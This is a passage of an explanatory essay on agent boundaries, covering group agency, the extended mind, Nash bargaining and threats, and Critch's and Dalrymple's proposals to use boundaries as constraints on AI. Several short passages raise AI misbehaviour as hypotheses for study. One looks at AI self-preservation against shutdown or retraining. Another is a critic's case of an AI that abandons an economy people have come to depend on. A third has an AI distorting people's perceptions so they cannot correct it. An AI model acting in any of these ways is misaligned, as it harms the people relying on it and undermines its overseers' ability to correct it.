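John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before any offers arrive, they can agree that John will sometimes allow the first change and David will sometimes allow the second, choosing the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before.

Suppose that without the contract David and John would end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. If the contract moves ten percentage points from mushroom to anchovy, and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, the percentages become 20%, 30% and 50%. David's expected utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1, and John's from 2.1 to 2.2.

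If David and John both give up their vetoes completely, the group ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, a ranking neither of them has. The group now has a utility function, but it came from a contract between them, and a different contract could have produced a different function.

The argument requires three options, where the group prefers one to another and can't compare either with the third. The committee in the first example had no such trio, because pepperoni and mushroom were the only pair it couldn't compare. Once money is included, it has one, because it prefers pepperoni plus a pound to pepperoni alone and can't compare either with mushroom.

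*Why Not Subagents?* lists several weaknesses. The members may disagree about which offers are likely, so that no contract appeals to both. They also plan ahead when they sign the contract but judge each later offer as if it were the last. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* objects that this short-sighted use of the veto is only one way to decide with incomplete preferences. For example, if David and John knew they would be offered anchovy and then pepperoni, they could agree to accept both offers without having a complete ranking of pizzas.

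### Can a group have its own attitudes?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. Their argument starts with judgements, such as those of a university committee that must grant tenure if a candidate is good enough at research, teaching and administration, and refuse it otherwise.

| | Research | Teaching | Administration | Grant tenure? |
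|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but majority votes accept each of the three conditions for tenure and reject tenure itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes two ways to avoid this: a group can vote only on the conclusion, or it can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results. Under the second procedure, this committee grants tenure although every member thinks it shouldn't.

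List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that the difficulty is general. No voting procedure for logically connected questions can meet all of the following conditions:

- It accepts any consistent and complete set of views from each member.
- It always produces a consistent and complete set of views for the group.
- It gives all members equal weight.
- It settles each question only by the members' views on that question, and treats all questions alike.

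A group can avoid inconsistency by requiring a large majority. With four questions, more than three-quarters must agree, which in a committee of three means everyone. This committee would then refuse tenure and have no view on research, teaching or administration. As with the pizzas, it would gain consistency by leaving some matters undecided. List and Pettit reject this because groups would too often have no view. They prefer to give up the last condition and let the group's answer to one question depend on its answers to others.

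Two groups whose members hold matching views can then reach different views as groups if they use different procedures. List and Pettit conclude that we can't explain such a group's behaviour from its members' attitudes alone, and should treat the group as an agent that forms its own attitudes.

Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, replies that this argument assumes people vote sincerely. Suppose the tenure committee votes on the premises, and Member 1 cares mainly about refusing tenure. Member 1 can pretend to think the teaching is poor. The vote on teaching is then two to one against, and the committee refuses tenure, as all three members wanted. It also records that the teaching is poor, which two of its three members believe is false. Member 1's aims explain this judgement, which would puzzle someone who treated the committee as an agent with its own beliefs.

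Moen concludes that we should explain what groups do by their members' strategies, and stop treating groups as agents. This works well when members care mostly about the result. But members might care more about giving an honest opinion of the candidate's teaching than about the result, and a committee of such people would grant tenure to a candidate none of them thinks should have it. Explaining that decision requires the procedure as well as the members' opinions, but not obviously a further mind that wants the candidate to have tenure.

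### Minds that reach past the skin

In 1998 Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can include objects outside the body. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for other people, and that Otto therefore believed the museum was at that address even before he looked.

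Markov blankets seem to count against this. Clark discusses the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who places the mind's boundary where sensory signals arrive and where the brain's predictions about movement leave it, mainly in the spinal cord. Hohwy considers this boundary a Markov blanket, with even the rest of the body outside it.

Clark replies that an organism has many blankets, which can change, and that theorists emphasise different ones depending on what they want to explain. He also cites experiments in which people read emotional sentences. Botox injections that stiffened their faces slowed their reading, and in a later study, a treatment that increased feedback from the face sped it up. Clark takes such results to suggest that people process these sentences partly through facial movement.

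But a cause of a process needn't be part of it. Bad lighting slows reading too, and few people would count the lamp as part of the reader's mind. Both sides' arguments are also weakened because there may be one blanket around Otto's brain and another around Otto and his notebook. To show which of them contains his mind, Clark still has to appeal to the notebook's role in Otto's life, as in the original argument.

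Counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind needn't change his goals. If a prankster alters the museum's address in the notebook, we can describe this either as planting false information in Otto's surroundings or as tampering with his memory. Under either description, he wants to see the museum and walks to the wrong street.

The case is different if the notebook also stores his intentions. Suppose his sister writes "visit my sister on Sunday" in it, imitating his handwriting. If the boundary is at his skin, she has deceived him about his plans, but if it includes the notebook, she has given him a new intention. Both descriptions predict the same visit, but they differ on whether the intention was his before he read it.

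### The size of a goal

The biologist Michael Levin proposes measuring a self by what it tries to control. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, which he wrote with Giovanni Pezzulo, describes a system's "cognitive light cone", the extent in space and time of the largest goal it can pursue. A bacterium responds to the sugar near it, while a person can buy sugar for next week's cake or try to stabilise food prices over the coming century.

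On this view, a whole can have goals that none of its parts has. A single cell regulates its own chemistry over distances of microns and periods of minutes. Cells that share electrical signals can work together towards the shape of an organ, as when an axolotl regrows a lost limb.

Pezzulo and Levin's example of newt kidneys is better evidence of a tissue-level goal. A cross-section of a kidney tubule normally contains eight to ten cells around a hollow centre. When experimenters gave the cells extra copies of the genome, the cells grew larger and fewer of them formed the same structure. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent around itself to leave a hollow. The tissue reached the same result by a different mechanism, as one would expect if the tubule were its goal. However, cells following local rules might also produce this flexibility, even if nothing in the tissue represents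 a tubule.

The size of a light cone is also hard to reduce to one number. Pezzulo and Levin note that a honey bee may navigate over long distances but plan only a short time ahead. And size doesn't determine what the goals are, since raising food prices for a century is as large a goal as lowering them for a century. An observer has to find out what a system is trying to do before measuring how far its goals extend.

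### One algorithm in two bodies

An agent could also be spread over separate places. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the function it computes. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch remarks that such an agent draws its boundary around every part of the world that runs the same function, and counts all of them as itself.

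In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two exact copies of a program, in separate robots, each choose to cooperate or defect. They get £3 each if both cooperate and £1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets £5 and the other gets nothing. The table gives the best option for three ways of drawing the agent's boundary and two utility functions.

| The agent | Its options | Best for money to this robot | Best for money to both |
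|---|---|---|---|
| One robot, with the other's choice fixed | Cooperate or defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| The program in both robots | Both cooperate or both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| A team of two separate players | Any pair of choices | This one defects, the other cooperates | Both cooperate |

In the first row, defecting earns this robot £2 more if the other cooperates and £1 more if the other defects. In the second row, the copies can't choose differently, so the robot gets £3 if both cooperate and £1 if both defect. The payoffs and utility function are the same in both rows, but the agent's options differ. The third row includes two outcomes that exact copies can never produce. If the agent cares about money for both robots, it cooperates wherever the boundary is.

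Defining the agent as the program, so that both robots count as "itself", doesn't determine whose money it values. Suppose the robot on the left can give up £1 so that the one on the right gets £5, and the one on the right has no decision to make. The program will give up the pound if it values money for both robots equally, and keep it if it values money only for the robot on the left.

Critch also asks how two programs would recognise that they compute the same function. If a programmer adds a line that makes one of them defect on Tuesdays, the two still agree on the other six days but are no longer exact copies. Critch thinks functional decision theory only moves the problem of drawing boundaries from physical space into the space of possible algorithms.

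### Model, instance and persona

AI systems based on language models raise this problem in practice, because many copies of one model can run at once. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* (2025) compares these systems to Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah whose many trunks share one root system, so that the number of trees depends on whether one counts trunks or root systems. Kulveit warns against assuming that AI systems are individuals in the way people are.

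A goal could belong to the model (the trained network), to one running instance of it (such as a single conversation), or to the persona (the character the model presents). For an instance, self-preservation could mean keeping the conversation open, while for the model it could mean preventing engineers from retraining the network. A persona could survive the loss of both if the engineers trained a new network to present the same character.

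When a system says "I don't want to be shut down", we can't tell from that statement alone which of these it means. An experimenter could make it choose between them, for example by asking whether it would end the conversation to keep the network unchanged, or replace the network with one that preserves the character. Its answers could still depend on which character the experimenter's instructions evoke, so the experimenter would have to repeat the test with different characters.

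## Can boundaries settle how agents with conflicting preferences bargain?

Suppose two neighbours, Ines and Tom, can earn 10 units of money by farming together but nothing apart. Each wants as much money as possible, so both prefer any division that gives each of them something to no deal. Their preferences alone therefore don't determine how they will divide the money.

Interacting repeatedly doesn't settle how two agents will divide the gains from cooperating. Results called folk theorems show that a very wide range of divisions can be stable in repeated interactions, because each agent can punish the other for breaking their agreement. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argues that utility theory and game theory lack a concept that would help here, the boundary of a living system.

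### Where to put zero

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the zero point of a utility function arbitrary, which makes it hard to use utilities to divide money fairly. Suppose a mediator is dividing 10 units of money between Ines and Tom. The mediator measures each person's utility by the amount they get and picks the division with the largest product of utilities. Each person then gets 5, for a product of 25. But if x is the amount Ines gets, x − 4 represents her preferences just as well as x does. If the mediator uses x − 4 for Ines instead, the largest product comes from giving her 7 and Tom 3, so Tom loses 2 units to Ines because of an arbitrary constant.

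John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 gets rid of the constant by measuring each utility from a disagreement point (d₁, d₂), which is what the two sides get if they fail to agree. It picks the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

Adding 4 to Ines's utility function adds 4 to both u₁ and d₁, so u₁ − d₁ stays the same. Doubling the function doubles every product, so the same agreement has the largest product.

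If both fallbacks are 0, the solution gives 5 each. If Ines instead has a garden that would earn her 4 on its own, the fallbacks are (4, 0), and (x − 4)(10 − x) is largest when x = 7, so Ines gets 7 and Tom gets 3. Each receives their fallback plus half of the 6 units that working together adds.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also starts from the disagreement point, but it divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could gain from a deal the other would still accept. It agrees with Nash's solution in the two cases above, but the two differ if both fallbacks are 0 and Tom has no use for more than 4 units. Nash's solution then gives Ines 6 and Tom 4, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ines 7.14 and Tom 2.86, because Ines could gain at most 10 and Tom at most 4.

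### What a threat is worth

When utility is linear in money, Nash's solution gives Ines 5 + (d₁ − d₂)/2, so Tom gains half a unit for every unit by which he can lower her fallback. If he can threaten to trample her garden, the fallbacks drop from (4, 0) to (0, 0) and the deal moves from (7, 3) to (5, 5). He doesn't have to carry out the threat if Ines believes it. The threat helps him even if trampling would leave him 1 unit worse off. The fallbacks are then (0, −1) and the deal is (5.5, 4.5), which still gives Tom 1.5 more than he would get without the threat.

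Critch concludes that a negotiator's fallback, or BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"), is constant only if something protects it from what happens during the negotiation. For many people, the protected fallback is to go home. But someone who receives an unacceptable threat may call the police instead, which changes the threatener's fallback too. Norms such as minding one's own business and not threatening to attack people therefore make bargaining simpler, because everyone can go home and do their own thing.

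Nash noticed the problem himself. His 1953 paper on cooperative games, the standard treatment of threats, makes the fallbacks part of the game. Each side first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and then they bargain from the resulting disagreement point. Suppose Ines can threaten to block the lane to Tom's house, though blocking it would also hurt her. Each cell lists the fallbacks and then the deal, with Ines first.

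| | Tom would stay at home | Tom would trample the garden |
|---|---|---|
| Ines would work her garden | (4, 0), deal (7, 3) | (0, −1), deal (5.5, 4.5) |
| Ines would block the lane | (3, −2), deal (7.5, 2.5) | (−1, −3), deal (6, 4) |

Tom gets a better deal by threatening to trample Ines's garden, whatever she threatens, and Ines gets a better deal by threatening to block the lane. So both make these threats and settle on (6, 4). In this theory, the disagreement point comes from each side's power to hurt the other, and no fences are needed. However, the theory assumes that both sides are bound to carry out their threats. Ines might reasonably doubt that Tom would give up 1 unit to trample her garden once the talks had failed.

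### Fences as fallbacks

Critch proposes to find the disagreement point by looking for protections that already exist. The first test is whether each agent has a strong physical boundary around it. If not, the second is whether a social convention protects the boundary. If that fails too, the third is whether the agents would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew which side they would be on. If any of these holds, each agent can withdraw behind its boundary and use what it has there. With a good fence around the garden, the fallback payoffs are (4, 0) and the deal is (7, 3).

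Critch labels this part of his essay "research ideas". He doesn't state an axiom about boundaries or prove that agents who satisfied one would reach any particular agreement. The boundary also only partly determines the disagreement point, since the value of 4 comes from what the garden yields and how much Ines values it.

A fence also doesn't prevent every change to a fallback. Suppose the garden depends on water from Tom's well and would earn only 1 without it. Tom can shut off the water without entering Ines's land, and the deal then becomes (5.5, 4.5). It isn't clear whether he has made a threat or merely chosen how to use his own well. Someone could say that Ines is entitled to the water, but the position of the fence doesn't settle whether she has that right.

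### Bargaining over the fallbacks

Critch notes that wars are mostly about violated boundaries and where the new ones will be, so the boundary is one of the things in dispute. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the essay, suggests that agents who can affect each other's fallbacks will bargain over those too. If one bargain fails, the conflict escalates and they try another, with tighter and less comfortable boundaries. Nesov thinks this may continue until the agents can no longer judge how good an outcome is.

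Suppose the neighbours have to agree on how to live side by side before they discuss a joint farm. Living in peace is worth 4 in total (the garden's yield). Without an agreement, they end up in open conflict at (−1, −3). Peace therefore adds 8 units, and Nash's solution gives each of them 4 of these, which leaves them at (3, 1). This means Ines pays Tom 1 unit to leave her garden alone. With (3, 1) as the fallback for the talks about the farm, the deal is (6, 4), the same as if they had bargained straight from the conflict.

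This happens because, with linear utilities, each round of bargaining preserves the gap between the two sides. A fence that both sides are willing to renegotiate therefore has no effect on the deal. A fence affects the deal only if it changes what would happen in the final conflict, for instance because Tom can't get over it or the police would come if he did. In his first two questions, Critch looks for protections of roughly this kind. His third question concerns such a protection only if the agents also have some reason to keep a promise they would have made.

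The "coco" (cooperative/competitive) solution, by Kalai and Kalai, also does without a constant fallback. It gives each side half of the most they could earn together, then adjusts for the advantage each could secure by competing. For the neighbours, half of the most they could earn together is 5 each. The adjustment is 1, half the gap of 2 in the last cell of the table, so the result is again (6, 4).

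Critch has reservations about the coco solution because it assumes transferable utility, and nobody has a good way to compare one person's utility with another's. John Wentworth replied that the solution works without such comparisons if the sides can pay each other in money or something similar, and the stakes are small enough that utility is roughly linear in it. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that the stakes aren't small in the games that matter most, such as superintelligent systems deciding what to do with the resources of the universe. Wentworth guessed that the idea could extend to smooth curves, but said he hadn't looked into it. Curvature can change the result. If Ines's utility were the square root of her money and both fallbacks were 0, Nash's solution would give her only 3.33 of the 10 units.

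Jan Kulveit disputed that boundaries were missing, since Friston's school and the study of autopoiesis (how systems produce and maintain themselves) have long stressed that living things need them. Critch agreed, but replied that his claim was about utility-based fields such as economics and game theory. That seems fair, because a Friston blanket supplies neither a disagreement point nor a ranking of outcomes.

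### A norm that strangers could share

Critch also conjectures that very different agents could come to share a preference for respecting boundaries. He suggests in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries, because mutual information and causation mean the same thing to everyone. A boundary would then be a Schelling point, an option that agents converge on without discussion because each expects the others to choose it. He presents this as speculation and thinks there is a theorem to prove.

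Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. Observers can often find a boundary by measuring how much information variables share, whereas they have to infer preferences from behaviour. This is his main reason for expecting boundaries to have a special role in bargaining.

Observers who choose different time steps, or sort a boundary's features differently, can measure different leaks in the same system, so they won't automatically agree about its boundaries. Agreeing on where a boundary is also doesn't give anyone a reason to respect it. Critch's example of a shared norm is the Belmont Report, which sets out how American scientists should treat human subjects and emphasizes the subjects' autonomy. But people wrote it to protect other people, so it is weak evidence about what unrelated kinds of agents would agree on.

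One commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* thinks that people already rely on boundaries too much and end up lonely. The commenter also describes cases with no fixed boundary. A baby acquires its boundaries over years, a dying person gradually loses theirs, and two people locked in a closet can't have much personal space. The commenter would instead ask which boundaries work well for a given situation and goal. If that is right, Critch's proposal is circular in some cases, because Ines and Tom would have to agree on their goals before they could know their fallbacks.

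### Crossing a boundary and violating it

Agents often benefit from letting others in, so a norm against every crossing would be too strict. Critch gives the example of two paramecia (single-celled organisms), Alex and Bailey. Alex opens its membrane to exchange DNA with Bailey. If this leaves Bailey's decision rule working, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. The same DNA might cross if Alex forced its way in, so an observer can't identify a violation just by measuring infiltration.

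This test has trouble with deception. A decision rule takes perceptions as inputs, so if Alex releases a chemical that makes Bailey open its membrane, Bailey is still following its own rule. In «Boundaries», Part 3b, Critch counts interfering with a person's perceptions as a violation, at least when an AI system does it to stop the person from correcting the system. That would rule out the chemical. But every message changes somebody's perceptions, so the definition needs a way to distinguish interference from ordinary communication.

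Permission also has limits. In an example from Critch, you invite an electrician into your home to fix a thermostat. If the electrician rigs the thermostat to send emails to your mother from your account, that is a violation, even though you let them in and the work is electrical.

A conflict can also end because one agent changes what it wants. People's preferences tend to drift towards those of the people around them, and Critch thinks this helps them cooperate. He regards letting someone change your preferences as opening a boundary, and points out that there is no accepted rule for when to do this, comparable to Bayes' theorem for updating beliefs. The lack of a rule matters in bargaining because Tom could make Ines's fallback worth less to her without touching the garden, by persuading her that its vegetables aren't worth eating.

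### Privacy and free will

Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames* interprets a boundary without referring to physical objects. The boundary maintains an agent's privacy by keeping information inside, and the agent's free will by preventing outside features from controlling the inside. In Critch's terms, these correspond to low exfiltration and low infiltration.

Privacy and free will both affect what an agent gets from a negotiation. Suppose Tom can make Ines one final offer on how to split 10. If he knows that she will accept anything above 4, he can offer her 4.01 and keep 5.99. If he knows only that her fallback is somewhere between 0 and 8, she may refuse such a low offer. Privacy therefore protects her share even if Tom never touches her garden. Free will, in Garrabrant's sense, protects her ability to refuse.

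An agent that can predict people very well might not treat them as parties to a negotiation at all. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), the AI researcher David Dalrymple suggests that an AI system could use boundaries to identify the humans in its model of the world and then treat them as players in a cooperative game, even if it could simulate them like background characters. He says he hasn't thought much about this idea.

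### Boundaries as constraints on AI systems

Dalrymple's main proposal uses boundaries as constraints. He introduced the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), written under the name davidad. The hypothesis is that there is a set of features humans can understand, that keeping all of them near zero is feasible, and that doing so would very probably prevent an existential catastrophe. He hoped that boundary violations could serve as these features. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes his shorter version, "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which he considered much less ambitious than teaching an AI system human values.

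The boundary constraint is meant to replace bargaining. Dalrymple doubted that humans could be full parties to a deal over values among superintelligent systems, so he wanted to keep such systems confined and accept from them only plans that demonstrably leave people's boundaries alone. This could work even if the systems didn't value people for their own sake. The constraint would cover violence and pandemics, but it wouldn't require a system to cure cancer, because cancer happens inside a person's Markov blanket.

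In the dialogue, Dalrymple agrees that protecting boundaries isn't enough for safety and that other requirements, such as clean air and water, would need separate rules. He also accepts that a simple ban on crossing boundaries would make an overzealous system stop a surgeon from removing a tumour, even if the patient had consented. Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" would deal with such cases, but Dalrymple doesn't see how to work out the mathematics.

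In a comment on the compilation, a critic describes an AI system that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, although the system has crossed nobody's boundary. Tom's well is a milder version of this case. The compilation's author replies that if the system had promised its support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. But then the rule protects people only if somebody obtained the promise. The critic also argues that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right. In response, the compilation's author considers minimising the total number of violations, but dislikes how close that comes to utilitarianism and leaves the matter open.

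A commenter on the dialogue doubts that there is always a boundary to find. The edges of property and towns depend on local law and custom. It is also hard to say when a fetus gets its own boundary, or how much of a toxin one person may expose another to, since everyone breathes out carbon dioxide.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a research programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives a sample safety requirement that mentions harm instead of boundaries:

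P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, but would not be if it did nothing) < 1/10,000.

Here "doing nothing" works rather like a disagreement point, because it sets the level below which the AI system should almost never push anyone. When the comparison starts matters as much as the choice of fallback did for Ines and Tom. If it starts before the system takes over the economy, abandoning people later counts as harm, because they would have kept their own skills without the system. If it starts once they already depend on the system, abandoning them is the same as doing nothing, so it meets the requirement.

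The programme has since moved away from these questions. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), it dropped its plan to fund specialised machine learning because general AI models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected. By April 2026 he had handed the programme over to Nora Ammann (ARIA, 2026). Her new plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), runs until the end of 2027 and concentrates on tools for mathematically verifying software and other systems, starting with cybersecurity. It still describes safety requirements that compare harm with a do-nothing case, but it doesn't mention agents' boundaries.

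Ammann wants research on bargaining solutions that could combine different groups' views about which risks are acceptable. A team that used Nash's bargaining solution for this would have to decide what each group gets if they can't agree. If the groups were bargaining over a new system to control a power grid, the obvious candidate for that outcome would be the grid as it runs today.
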